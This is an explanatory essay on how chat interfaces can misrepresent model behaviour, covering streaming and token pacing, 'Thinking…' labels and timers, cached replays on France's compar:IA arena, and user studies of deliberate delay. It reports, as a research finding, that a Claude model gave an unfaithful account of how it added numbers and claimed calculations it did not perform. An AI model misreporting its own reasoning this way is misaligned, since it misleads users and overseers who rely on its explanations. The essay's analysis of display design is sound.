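# Do chat interfaces misrepresent what the underlying model is doing?

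## From the model to the screen: what a display can get wrong

A chat interface is the screen through which a person uses a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text how to continue any text it receives. In OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and the app of the Chinese company DeepSeek, a person types a message and a reply appears beneath it. These products also show signs of what is happening behind the reply. The words appear a few at a time, a line reads "Thinking…", a notice says the product has saved a fact about the user, a label names the model, and links to web pages appear under the answer. Few users have any other evidence of how the system works, so they are unlikely to notice when one of these signs is wrong.

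OpenAI's September 2026 *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users. The number of distinct people may be lower. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers used browser cookies to count people who had not logged in, so one person with two devices or two accounts could be counted twice. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way. Even with a generous discount for double counting, a display that misled one user in a thousand would mislead several hundred thousand people a week.

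### How a chat product assembles a reply

When someone asks a chatbot, "Is the city museum open on Monday?", the product first builds a prompt, which is all the text the model gets for one reply. The prompt contains the company's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools the model may use, earlier messages in the conversation, perhaps a stored fact such as the user's home town, and then the question. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this step for Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Codex inserts a description of which files it may change, any instructions from configuration files, and the user's current folder before the user's first message. Each item has a role, such as "developer" or "user", which determines how much weight it should have.

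Codex has to send the conversation history again with every new message because the model does not learn from the people who use it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) explains that the model's weights (the numbers set during training) stay fixed during ordinary use, and that anything it appears to remember about a user has to come back in through the prompt. The amount of text that fits is limited, so when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues from that.

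Software called a router may then decide which model answers. In June 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* described the default as "a single auto-switching system". By December the model used depended more on the thinking level the user chose, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* still warned that ChatGPT may switch to another model when a user reaches a usage limit.

The chosen model reads the prompt and writes its reply in tokens, each a word or part of one. *Andes* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "streaming", which may split into "stream" and "ing"; a word averages about 1.3 tokens. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, a sampling rule picks one, and the model repeats the step with that token added to the text. Because the tokens come out one by one, the product can show the answer as it arrives, which engineers call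 streaming.

Before they answer, many current models write a reasoning trace, a text in which they work through the problem. For the museum, the trace might include a remark that opening hours change and that a search would help. The model cannot search by itself, so it writes a tool call, a request for outside software to do something, such as search the web or run code. The product runs the search, adds the results to the prompt and calls the model again, and this can repeat. Bolin mentions that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

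Filters may check the text going in and coming out. The interface then shows a selection of all this. Codex receives a reply as a stream of labelled events. In Bolin's sample, some events carry fragments of a reasoning summary, a shorter text given in place of the trace, and others carry fragments of the answer. The stored reasoning also includes an encrypted block, which OpenAI's servers can decrypt. The interface's designers decide which events the user sees, how they are worded and when they appear.

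### Screen, logs, text and computation

A display can differ from the logs, from the text the model wrote, or from the computation inside the model. A product can represent one of these accurately and another badly.

The logs record which model ran, which searches it made, and when each token came out. Liu and colleagues built a system whose display lags behind the logs by design. The server sends tokens as soon as they are generated, and a "token pacer" on the user's device holds any surplus and releases it at reading speed. When they replayed real traffic through a widely used serving program, it delivered about 11 tokens a second, while they put reading speed at about 4.8. If a pacer were added at those rates, a 300-token answer would take about a minute to appear, although the model would have finished it in about 27 seconds.

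The text on the screen can also differ from what the model wrote. Lin reports that in the official DeepSeek app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite replies on politically sensitive subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. A reasoning summary is a milder case, in which a reader who sees only the summary cannot tell what it left out.

Finally, the model's text can reach the screen unchanged and still give a wrong account of how the model got its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal workings of a Claude model as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. A reasoning trace or explanation is faithful to the extent that it reports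 what produced the answer, so the model's explanation was unfaithful even though its answer was right.

Faithfulness also varies from question to question. When the same researchers gave the model a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched what they could observe inside it. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but they found no sign of one. Later experiments on reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 therefore measure faithfulness as a rate over many questions.

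A company can compare what its screen shows with its logs and its model's text at any time, but outsiders mostly cannot. Lin points out that when a company keeps a model's weights private, outsiders cannot tell a refusal that the model learned in training from one that a filter imposed. The model's computation is hard for everyone to check, including the company. Anthropic wrote in March 2025 that its models' strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers", and that its tracing method captured only a fraction of the computation and took a few hours of human effort for a prompt of a few dozen words.

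### Misrepresentation and harmless simplification

A display misrepresents the system if it contains a false statement, contains a true statement that suggests something false, or omits something that matters to a decision. Other gaps between what the model does and what the display shows are not misrepresentations.

The museum question can go wrong in each of these ways. If the screen reads "Searching the web" and no search ran, the statement is false. If the product opened the museum's website and lists it as a source, but the model took the opening hours from its training data, the link is accurate, but the user will still believe that the hours come from the museum. An omission occurs if the product replaces the early messages of a long conversation with a summary and the screen doesn't show this. If the user wrote in one of those messages that she uses a wheelchair, and the summary leaves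 this out, she will still see her message when she scrolls up and may rely on a recommendation that doesn't take it into account.

A display can misrepresent the model even if no one meant to mislead, and under American consumer-protection law a practice can likewise be deceptive without intent. Lin applies a comparable standard to popular claims about language models, calling a claim a misconception when it blurs a real distinction and "invites a mistaken inference about the system at issue".

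A simplification is harmless if it doesn't affect anyone's decisions. The token pacer probably meets this test. It can lead a reader to believe the model is still writing when it finished half a minute ago, but this affects none of her decisions, except perhaps whether to press the stop button to save electricity.

Designers can reasonably argue that they must simplify. According to Anthropic, a model performs billions of computations for every word it writes. No screen could show those in a form a person could read. People can read the logs, but showing hundreds of tool calls would bury the answer. People will also form a simplified picture of the system whatever the designer does. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) cites earlier research in which undergraduates pictured the internet as a "huge information resource", with no sense of the infrastructure underneath. They still managed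 to use it. The folder icon on a computer desktop is a similar fiction, and it helps people find their files.

Showing more detail can do harm. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten logic problems in the style of the American law-school admission test, with an AI to help. People who saw the full reasoning trace solved fewer problems than people who saw only the AI's answer. The full traces came from a different model, so the comparison is imperfect, but it counts against the idea that showing everything is the honest default.

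This argument shows that omission is not a fault in itself, but it does not excuse a false statement. A display that reads "Searching the web" when no search is happening could read "Working…" instead, which is shorter and true whenever the system is running. The hard cases are displays that are accurate but incomplete, where a fuller version would take more of the reader's time and attention. Whether the simplification is harmless in those cases depends on facts about readers, which nobody can learn by looking at the software.

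### Four questions about any display

For each display, we need to find out what appears on the screen, what the system is doing, what users believe, and whether that belief changes what they do.

Screenshots and product documents show what appears on screen, and logs, technical descriptions and laboratory work like Anthropic's show what the system is actually doing. It is harder to tell what a display leads people to believe, because they arrive with ideas of their own. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reports that only 28% of survey respondents knew that a chatbot guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Another 45% thought that it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% that it follows a script of prewritten replies, and 6% that a human in the background writes each answer. Regular users did no better, with 27% correct.

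We can't conclude from these numbers that chat screens cause the database idea, because it describes a search engine reasonably well and people may have carried it over from there. To show that a display causes a belief, a researcher has to show it to some people, withhold it from others, and compare their beliefs. The effect may also depend on the user. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* summarizes work by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro, who found that heavy users and people with a computer-science background took nonsensical replies as errors and carried on, while novices took them as the model acting on its own and found this uncanny.

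Some false beliefs do change behavior. In the interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), some participants thought that a chatbot's memory lasts only as long as one conversation. Users who think this start a new chat to "reset" a model stuck on a bad instruction. That works unless the product has saved the instruction and puts it into the new chat's prompt.

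*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports an experiment that presented language models to people as machines, tools or companions, then measured what people believed about the models and how much they relied on them. Presenting the models as machines reduced reliance on logically inconsistent answers. The paper claims an effect on reliance only "to some degree" and leaves open how the messages produced it.

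It is easier to ask people how much they trust the system, but their ratings do not show what they believe about it or how they use it. Two people can give a chatbot six out of seven, one because she thinks it looks up facts in a database and the other because it has been right all week. Someone who reports high trust may still check every answer, while someone in a hurry may paste a reply into an email despite reporting low trust.

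Relying on the system more can be good or bad. Accepting a correct answer is sensible, but accepting a wrong one is overreliance, so a study can detect overreliance only with questions that the AI gets wrong. Fernandes and colleagues therefore chose problems of which the models solved five out of ten. They also measured calibration, which is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. Someone who feels 80% sure of each of ten answers is well calibrated if about eight are correct.

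In their experiment, people who saw a summary of the reasoning reported more trust than people who saw only the answer, but solved no more problems. Participants in every group, including the one that saw no reasoning, substantially overestimated how well they had done. The researchers linked this overestimation to how pleasant people found the interface, not to how much they trusted it. Trust ratings alone would have shown that the summaries had an effect, but not that scores had not changed or that people were misjudging their own work.

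## Text that appears word by word: the French chatbot arena

In most chat products, streaming shows words in the order the model produced them. Companies use streaming mainly to make waiting easier. Google Cloud tells developers in its documentation that streaming makes the delay seem shorter and is most useful for long answers, which cause a delay when sent all at once.

The pace of the text is a poorer guide to what the model is doing, and a product can stream text that no model is writing at that moment. In 2026 a French government website began showing some visitors stored answers instead of new ones. Those visitors' votes are unusually good evidence of how much the way an answer is delivered affects what people think of it.

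### What the stream leaves out

In the research system Andes, the token pacer described in the previous section evens out the flow of words on the user's device, so the server can pause one person's answer to work on other people's requests. Liu and colleagues calculate that, because the server produces text faster than people read, it needs to work on one person's answer for only one second in every 2.3. This is an ideal figure that ignores the overhead of switching between requests. The reader would see a steady stream even though the model had stopped and restarted many times.

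The pieces of text on the screen need not match the model's steps either. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, keeping those before the first one it rejects. Several words then become final together, but the product can still show them one by one. Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, point out that many AI tools also display a flashing text cursor, although nobody is typing.

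Streaming can put words on the screen before a filter has checked the whole answer, so a reply can disappear halfway through, as Lin reports of the DeepSeek app. If the app replaces it with a refusal, the user may conclude that the model declined to answer, when other software stopped it mid-answer.

### Planning ahead, and models that do not write in order

Readers who see text appear one word at a time may think the model decides on each word as it appears. Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude's internal workings found a counterexample in poetry, where the model produced its words in order but planned the last word of a line before writing the first. The researchers gave a Claude model the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and let it write the second. Before it wrote any of that line, they detected "rabbit", the word that would end it, among the model's internal representations.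 When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

It is less clear how far ahead models plan in ordinary prose, since a rhyme constrains the end of a line unusually tightly. It is also unclear how many users wrongly think a chatbot picks each word as it goes. Most people in the survey described earlier did not know that a chatbot predicts the next word, so this idea is probably most common among people who know a little about how these models work.

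Diffusion language models, such as Inception's Mercury, start with a row of blanks or random tokens, predict many positions at once, and refine the text over several passes, so the end of a sentence may be in place before the middle. Some of these models work in blocks, finishing one stretch of text before starting the next. If a product waits for the finished text and then streams it from the first word to the last, the order on the screen isn't the order in which the model generated the text.

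An accurate display of a diffusion model would show words appearing and changing throughout the passage, and readers would probably dislike it. In one condition of their experiment, Zhou and colleagues made the characters of a text appear in random order. Participants found this uncomfortable to read and trusted the tool less than when the text appeared in order. One wrote that "it almost even seemed like it was erroring".

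### A random draw between fresh and stored answers

France's culture ministry and digital affairs directorate jointly run the website compar:IA, which Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues describe in *compar:IA* (2026). A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor can vote for the better answer before the site names the models. By February 2026 the site had collected more than 250,000 votes on 104 models. It publishes the votes for other researchers and developers, and uses them to rank the models on a public leaderboard.

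The site's designers knew that response speed might affect the votes. Termignon and colleagues expected faster responses to win more votes because they "may be perceived as more fluent or reliable", whatever their content.

On 16 March 2026 the site introduced a cache, a store of earlier answers that saves the cost of generating new ones. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (*Worth the Wait?*, 2026) realized that the cache had created an experiment. When a model had recently answered the same opening prompt, the server chose at random whether to have the model generate a new answer, which the visitor watched appear, or to replay one of that model's stored answers to the prompt. The cache kept up to five answers for each pairing of model and prompt, and deleted them once 48 hours had passed without anyone using that pairing.

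The developers wanted replays to look live. Their code split a stored answer into pieces, about fifteen for a longer answer, and paused for a fifth of a second after each, "to mimic real streaming behavior". A long answer would have taken about three seconds to appear, but a server fault cut the pause short whenever text arrived from the other model. The median replay took 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for the median fresh answer. A replayed answer therefore appeared almost at once, usually while the answer beside it was still appearing.

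Chen and colleagues do not report whether the site told visitors about replays, and Termignon and colleagues wrote before the cache existed. The developers wanted replays to look live, which suggests, but does not prove, that nothing on the screen marked them as replays.

Chen and colleagues identified 11,699 answers that the site could have replayed, and it replayed 65% of them. A stored answer exists only if someone has already asked the same question in the same words, so the sample is not typical of what people ask chatbots. It is full of short questions, such as what the capital of France is, and exercises that many people entered word for word. Ten prompts account for 62% of the sample. Within a given model and prompt, replayed and fresh answers were nearly the same length, and the visitors who received them had similar experience with the site and came at similar times of day, as one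 would expect if answers were replayed at random.

### Votes against the replayed text

Visitors preferred fresh answers to replays, which won only 22% of the 474 votes that picked a winner between the two. This figure could partly reflect which models and prompts happened to produce replays, so Chen and colleagues also compared votes on the same prompt, adjusting for the two models and the week. They scored each vote +1 if only the left-hand answer was a replay, −1 if only the right-hand answer was, and 0 if both or neither were. They then estimated how this score affected the left-hand answer's chance of winning. A replay lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points. The standard error is 4.4 points, so the true penalty probably lies between about 17 and 34 points.

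Every stored answer had first been streamed to another visitor, so the same text often appears in the data both streamed and replayed all at once. For 265 texts, visitors had picked a winner in both conditions. On average, these texts won 57% of such votes when they streamed and 29% when they appeared all at once. Not all of these cases were randomized, so the comparison is weaker as an experiment, but it shows that worse writing was not the reason replays lost.

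Replays might have lost because some stored answers were out of date, but the penalty was still 24.7 points when Chen and colleagues left out prompts that depend on the date or on current events. Replays might also have lost only because visitors could see the other answer being written. To check this, the researchers used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that visitors can give to a single answer. When both answers were fresh, 5.6% of answers received a thumbs-up. The rate was 3.0 points lower for a replay next to a fresh answer and 1.4 points lower for a replay next to another replay, so the contrast between the two sides of the screen explains only part of the penalty.

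Visitors could also attach labels about the answers' content to their votes. Relative to the answer beside it, the same text was 23.2 points less likely to be labelled "complete" when it appeared at once than when it streamed. It was also 12.2 points more likely to be labelled "superficial" and 7.0 points more likely to be labelled "incorrect", even though any mistakes in it were there both times. The labels were optional and visitors chose them along with the vote, so some may have picked a winner first and then looked for a reason.

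The penalty was large among people who chose a winner, but most visitors never voted. When both answers were fresh, an answer that the site could have replayed won about 11% of its conversations and lost about 11%. When the site did replay it, its wins fell by 1.5 percentage points and its losses rose by 2.3.

Even so, if the cache replayed one model's answers more often than other models' answers, that model would lose ground on the leaderboard for reasons unrelated to its writing. Researchers can correct for this because the public data mark which answers were replays.

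In October 2026 the developers changed the server so that each answer streams at its own pace, which should make replays look live, as they had planned. This may make the votes fairer, since a text would look much the same whether it was new or stored. But visitors would then see the model apparently writing a text it had finished earlier, typically about an hour before. This simplification is harmless when someone asks for the capital of France, but it could lead someone who asks about today's news to rely on an old answer. A small label reading "saved answer" would prevent that.

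### Longer waits

If people reward an answer because they can watch it being written, they might reward it more when the writing takes longer. Comparing fast and slow answers is a poor way to test this, because difficult questions get longer answers and some of the best models are slow. Chen and colleagues therefore measured how much longer each answer took than usual for the same model in the same month, with the same amount of text and reasoning. They then looked at delays that had nothing to do with the question. If a model was unusually slow for other visitors on a given day, it was probably slow for any particular visitor too, whatever she had asked.

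The server made such delays more common because, until the October change, waiting for one slow provider could hold up every other visitor's request. The analysis covers 324,029 conversations between February 2025 and May 2026 in which both answers were fresh.

Slower answers did no better in the vote. Based on these delays, doubling the time an answer took changed its chance of winning by an estimated −5.4 to +1.4 points. This doesn't contradict Tan and colleagues' 2026 finding that a pause before the first word can make an answer seem more thoughtful, because congestion slowed the whole answer, not just its start.

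Longer waits made visitors less likely to continue a conversation. They asked a second question in 23.1% of conversations, and doubling the wait lowered this share by about 1.3 percentage points. Most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations, where typical waits were close to a minute or longer. Votes can't capture this effect when both answers are slow, because they only record which of the two the visitor preferred.

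Chen and colleagues used WildChat to test whether the same happens in ordinary use. The project gave people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to collect their conversations. They analyzed 4,378,514 replies from April 2023 to July 2025, comparing models that people were using in the same hour. Users sent another message after 39.2% of replies. When congestion made a reply take nearly three times as long, that share fell by about 1.8 percentage points.

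The WildChat result is less certain than one might expect from the number of replies. When the researchers looked only at first replies, or only at the more advanced models, they could not distinguish the effect of congestion from zero. People also stop because they have what they came for, so asking fewer follow-up questions does not always leave them worse off.

### More apparent effort or easier reading?

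The arena's votes show that delivery changes how people judge content, but not that anyone held a false belief about the model. A visitor may have mistakenly thought that more work went into the streamed answer, when the same model had written both texts in the same way. But she may instead have found the streamed text easier to follow and skimmed the one that appeared all at once, which can easily make an answer seem superficial or incomplete. She may also have correctly taken the instant answer for a stock reply.

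If easier reading explains the penalty, the penalty should be larger for long answers, because a one-line answer takes no effort to read. The estimates fit this explanation, rising from 19.1 points for answers under 300 characters to 33.8 for medium ones and 48.1 for those over 1,500. However, a separate test for a trend with length was inconclusive, and longer answers also give people more apparent work to watch, which could produce the same pattern.

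In an experiment that bears on this more directly, Zhou and colleagues asked 297 people to imagine they were writers using an AI tool to continue a story or a business text. Everyone saw prepared passages appear in five styles, with passages and styles paired at random, and rated them on five-point scales from −2 to 2.

| How the text appeared | Words per minute | Comfort | Quality | Human-like | Trustworthy |
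|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 160 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Medium | 600 | 1.09 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Fast | 6,000 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Backwards | 600 | −0.10 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Random order | 600 | −0.31 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.39 |

People rated quality highest at the speed they found most comfortable, which was slightly faster than average reading speed. This favors the reading explanation, because if people had judged quality by apparent effort, the slowest text should have been rated highest. How trustworthy people found the tool and whether they would use it did not differ reliably across the three speeds that showed text in normal order.

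Some participants did infer things about the model from the speed. One wrote that slow text "gives you an illusion that the computer is using more power", and so leads people to assume the answer is accurate. This participant noticed the impression without being fooled by it. Others described the slow versions as detailed and the fast ones as lacking depth, although passages and speeds were paired at random.

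The style of presentation had little effect on quality ratings, accounting for about 2% of the variation in them, against 19% for comfort. In the arena, by contrast, delivery halved a text's share of wins. This may be because a vote forces a choice, so a slight preference can decide between two answers that are otherwise close. The arena's visitors also saw the two answers side by side, while Zhou and colleagues' participants saw one passage at a time.

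Attention may matter as well as ease of reading. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jin and Gong in which people accepted AI text more readily when it appeared word by word than line by line, because they felt more absorbed in it. The difference was smaller when people needed to understand the content.

Clearer evidence of a false belief comes from a much smaller study of simulated typing. In *Beyond Words*, Zhou and Hu (2024) had separate software "type" finished replies from an OpenAI model. One version typed the text plainly, another hesitated, and a third hesitated and also corrected itself. The software made these corrections by picking words at random and swapping them for synonyms, or by inserting and removing words, so they didn't reflect how the model produced its output. Participants chatted about hobbies with all three versions without knowing whether their partners were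 human.

Zhou and Hu could use data from only 11 people, and the differences in ratings were not statistically significant. Six of the 11 preferred the version that corrected itself, and some took its slowness as a sign that it was thinking about its answers. One participant suggested hiding the "intermediate output of the autoregressive model", having mistaken the scripted corrections for the model's own drafts. The display caused this false belief in someone who knew the technical vocabulary, so knowing how language models work does not always prevent such mistakes.

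Chen and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether people prefer unfolding text because it suggests effort or because it is easier to read. Everyone would get the same answers over the same length of time, but some people would see the text unfold at a readable pace, while others would see most of it arrive in a final burst. Half the participants would learn beforehand that software sets the pace, regardless of how much work the model did. If those participants have a weaker preference for unfolding text but find it just as comfortable to read, people had been inferring effort from the pace. If the preference stays the same, the text was easier to read.

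Before asking for any overall rating, they would also ask people how likely it is that a particular claim in the answer is correct, using claims the researchers know to be true or false. This would show whether delivery changes what people believe about the facts, or only the reasons they give for a choice they have already made.

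## "Thinking…" messages, timers and pauses

Until the first word of an answer arrives, a chat product shows a waiting display, such as an animation, the word "Thinking…", a count of seconds or a line about progress. Reasoning models can take long enough for users to wonder what is happening, and this display is often the only information they have.

### What drives the animation, the words and the clock

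Users can infer very little from an animation. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Katebi and colleagues, 2025) lists those in use in May 2025. ChatGPT had a pulsating black dot, Claude a pulsing star-like shape and Meta AI a spinning wheel. A user who takes a pulsing dot to mean that the reply hasn't started will usually be right.

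A waiting animation doesn't help users tell a long wait from a fault. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its coding assistant, because some users were waiting so long that the interface seemed frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April, after users said they would rather start with the more capable setting and choose lower effort for simple tasks. A more informative waiting display might have made the change unnecessary.

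Claude Code also shows a changing word beside its animation. The defaults include "Photosynthesizing" and "Moonwalking", according to Classmethod's *I felt soothed by Claude Code's Spinner Verbs*, and Anthropic has published neither an official list nor the code behind it. Anthropic explains in its settings guide that users can replace the words with their own. The replacements then appear whatever the model is doing.

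Few people would take "Moonwalking" literally, but a word like "planning" is easier to believe. gentic.news' *How to Use Claude Code's Loading Verbs to Track Agent Activity* describes the words as "real-time indicators of which subagent or process is active" that can help users decide when to wait and when to intervene. One website's mistake doesn't show how many users share it, but anyone who took this advice might interrupt a task because of a decorative word.

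Google's Gemini CLI shows tips in the same area as its "Thinking..." message. Its developers added the prefix "Tip:" to distinguish these tips from model activity, according to change notes on GitHub.

Progress lines are harder to check. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Code would show "still thinking", "thinking more" and "almost done thinking", without explaining what triggers each message. The trigger might be elapsed time, the number of tokens so far or something else. "Almost done thinking" is a forecast, and it is difficult to make because a model that writes one token at a time has no fixed length to reach. If the forecast depends only on elapsed time, it will tend to be wrong for unusually long tasks, when users most want to know how much longer they have to wait.

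The "Thinking" indicator in the Claude app has a timer "showing how long Claude has been processing", according to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*. The guide does not define "processing", so it is unclear whether the timer includes time spent in a queue or waiting for a web search. Claude Code's timer is easier to interpret because the settings guide explains that the line shown after a reply, such as "Cooked for 1m 6s", gives the duration of the turn.

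ChatGPT has shown lines such as "Thought for 12 seconds" since OpenAI's early reasoning models. In its guide to GPT-6, OpenAI describes the thinking levels users can choose but doesn't explain what the reported time measures. The guide also says an answer may begin while ChatGPT "continues thinking", so the start of the answer no longer means the reasoning has ended.

Design guides for developers suggest how these timers can work. Amazon Web Services' Cloudscape Design System defines the thinking duration as the "total time spent in the thinking state", which ends when the reasoning finishes or the user skips it. assistant-ui's *Thinking indicator* describes a ready-made chat component in which the developer supplies both the label and the elapsed time as plain text. To show a live count, the developer starts a separate timer when there is a label to display. That timer measures how long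 the label has been on the screen, which may differ from how long the model has been reasoning. Claude and ChatGPT may do this differently.

### Why seconds are a poor measure of work

The time in a message such as "Thought for 30 seconds" depends on how fast the model generates tokens as well as how many it generates. A reasoning trace of 1,200 tokens takes 30 seconds at 40 tokens a second and 10 seconds at 120, though the model does the same work in both cases. A user who sees the longer time may wrongly assume that more work went into the answer.

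If the clock also includes queues and tool calls, the number on the screen is:

seconds shown = time in the queue + (reasoning tokens ÷ tokens per second) + time waiting for tools

Thirty seconds could mean that the model generated 3,600 tokens at 120 tokens per second, or that it generated 400 tokens in 10 seconds and waited 20 seconds for a slow website. Token counts are a better measure of work, but only for comparing answers from the same model, because a larger model generally does more computation for each token.

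Developers have been able to set a model's reasoning budget in tokens. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* includes an example with a budget of 10,000 tokens, which would take 250 seconds to use up at 40 tokens a second and 83 seconds at 120. Several of Anthropic's newest models no longer accept a token budget, and developers choose an effort level instead.

People who use the chat apps also choose between named levels. ChatGPT's thinking slider has settings such as Instant, Medium and High, with no stated number of seconds or tokens. An earlier version was called "thinking time", as in TechRadar's *You can now toggle GPT-5's thinking time for faster or smarter answers*. "Level" is the better word, since responses at the same setting can take different amounts of time on different days.

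A timer still helps users decide whether to keep waiting, but the label "Thought for 30 seconds" is true only if the model was reasoning the whole time. "Answered after 30 seconds" would be true whatever caused the delay.

### The labor illusion and deliberate delay

People often value a service more when they can see it working for them. Ryan Buell and Michael Norton named this the labor illusion in 2011. In their experiments with simulated travel and dating websites, people sometimes preferred a site that made them wait while it showed its work to one that returned identical results at once, even though the slower site did no extra work.

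A chatbot that only pauses shows no work, so the same thing might not happen. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* with 240 American adults who used AI assistants at least once a month. Each participant did three tasks with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tasks were either creative, such as writing a slogan, or about advice, such as improving a reply to a friend who wants to become an artist. Each group waited a different time for the first word of every reply: 2, 9 or 20 seconds.

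A cursor pulsed during the wait, with no "thinking" label. The server started the model immediately and withheld its output until the wait ended, so longer waits did not mean the model was doing more work.

Participants then rated the replies on seven-point scales. The average rating for thoughtfulness was 5.76 with 2-second waits, 6.09 with 9 seconds and 6.11 with 20. For usefulness, it was 6.19 with 2 seconds and 6.44 with 9. The paper's abstract also reports higher usefulness ratings with 20 seconds than with 2, but the detailed comparisons support an increase only for 9 seconds.

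The wait explained only about 4% of the variation in thoughtfulness ratings. Tan and colleagues also tested seven ratings, which makes a chance finding more likely. A common correction for seven tests requires a p-value below about 0.007. The p-value for thoughtfulness was 0.007, right at that threshold, and the p-value for usefulness was 0.028, which is above it.

The wait had no reliable effect on the other five ratings, including trust and clarity, or on how demanding participants found the tasks. The pause may have changed what participants thought of the replies, but they sent about as many prompts and copied text about as often whatever the delay. The tasks had no right answers, so the experiment could not measure overreliance.

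Of the 140 participants who said they had noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, while 63 said it made little or no difference. Another 14% suspected a technical problem, and one person who had waited 20 seconds wondered whether the internet connection had failed. Participants were asked how delays had affected their judgment of qualities such as "thoughtfulness", which may have encouraged some of them to mention deliberation.

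In a master's thesis, *Investigating the Effects of Response Times in Human-AI Communication on User Perception*, Lavnikevich (2026) asked more directly whether people believed the answers. Participants received prewritten answers to simple and complex questions after 0.4 or 6 seconds, and knew that half the answers were wrong. Lavnikevich expected quick answers to seem more believable for simple questions and slow answers for complex ones. The results leaned this way in a text chat with 36 people but not in a voice version with 34, and the predicted pattern was not statistically significant in either. Samples this small could easily miss a modest effect.

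Only half the answers were right, but participants believed 64.7% of all answers in the text chat and 68.2% in the voice version. They must therefore have believed at least 29% of the wrong answers in the text chat and at least 36% in the voice version.

How people interpret a pause may depend on how fast they expect the system to be. Lavnikevich describes a 2020 study by Efendić and colleagues in which people thought better of slow human answers to difficult tasks but worse of slow answers from an algorithm, because they expected computers to be quick. Tan and colleagues, however, cite a study in which people judged slower algorithmic advice to be more accurate. If users come to expect instant answers from chatbots, they may increasingly interpret a pause as a fault.

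Tan and colleagues suggest that developers of writing assistants and research tools might slow replies on purpose. One argument is that a short delay gives people time to think for themselves, and some earlier studies found that delays made people less likely to follow bad AI advice. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, only five people described using the wait productively, for example to reread the instructions.

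The same researchers warn that artificial pauses can be deceptive. They cite Shi's term "performative deliberation" for hesitations and slow pacing that imitate mental effort. They recommend telling users about intentional pacing or letting them control it. They also suggest filling a pause with a question such as "What would you expect the answer to include?", which would give the user a reason to think during the wait without implying that the model is thinking.

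Typing indicators raise a similar problem. In a messaging app, moving dots mean that another person is writing, but in a chatbot they mean only that a reply is coming. Maslych and colleagues cite research in which a typing indicator strengthened novice users' sense of being with someone. They also cite studies in which people preferred a short delay to an instant reply because it seemed more realistic.

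One experiment compared an ordinary loading signal with imitated thinking. Participants in virtual reality talked to animated characters that used a language model and replied after delays of 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. During the delay, a character either did nothing, displayed a loading icon with a sound, or touched its chin or the back of its head and said something like "Hmm, let's see..." The loading icon had no significant effect on people's experience. The gestures and filler speech made the characters seem quicker to respond, especially when the delay was long.

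The software chose these gestures and phrases at random, so they carried no information about the model. But this imitation of thought made waits feel shorter than the accurate signal did, which gives companies a reason to use such displays even if they don't intend to mislead anyone.

### A thinking pane written for the user

Some products also show text during the wait. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) studied how such text affects people who ask a chatbot for help with personal problems. The 234 American participants each described a habit they wanted to improve and a difficult feeling to GPT-4o. A third saw no thinking display. The others saw a "thinking" pane for five seconds before the reply, whose text emphasized either emotional support or expertise.

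The researchers used a separate prompt to have GPT-4o write the text in the pane, a sentence or two about the chatbot's "values and intentions", so the text was not the model's reasoning. They gave GPT-4o the same instructions for the reply in all three groups. For example, one participant felt guilty about spending too little time with their parents. According to the expertise pane, the chatbot would offer "evidence-based strategies and insights from psychological studies", and its reply suggested setting aside time each week for calls or visits.

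The table gives average ratings across both problems. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group that saw no display.

| Rating | No display | Emotional support | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional responsiveness (0–100) | 35.2 | 49.1* | 39.2 |
| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 61.7 | 65.4 | 71.6* |
| Overall empathy (0–100) | 45.8 | 55.6* | 52.2 |
| Warmth (1–7) | 4.01 | 4.71* | 4.22 |
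| Competence (1–7) | 5.19 | 5.29 | 5.58 |
| Respect (1–7) | 5.26 | 5.51 | 5.49 |
| Desire to use again (1–7) | 3.79 | 4.36 | 4.24 |

The panes did not reliably affect how competent or respectful the chatbot seemed, or whether people wanted to use it again. Their effects were also similar whether people had asked about feelings or habits. People rated the chatbot as more emotionally responsive when they had asked about feelings, whichever display they saw.

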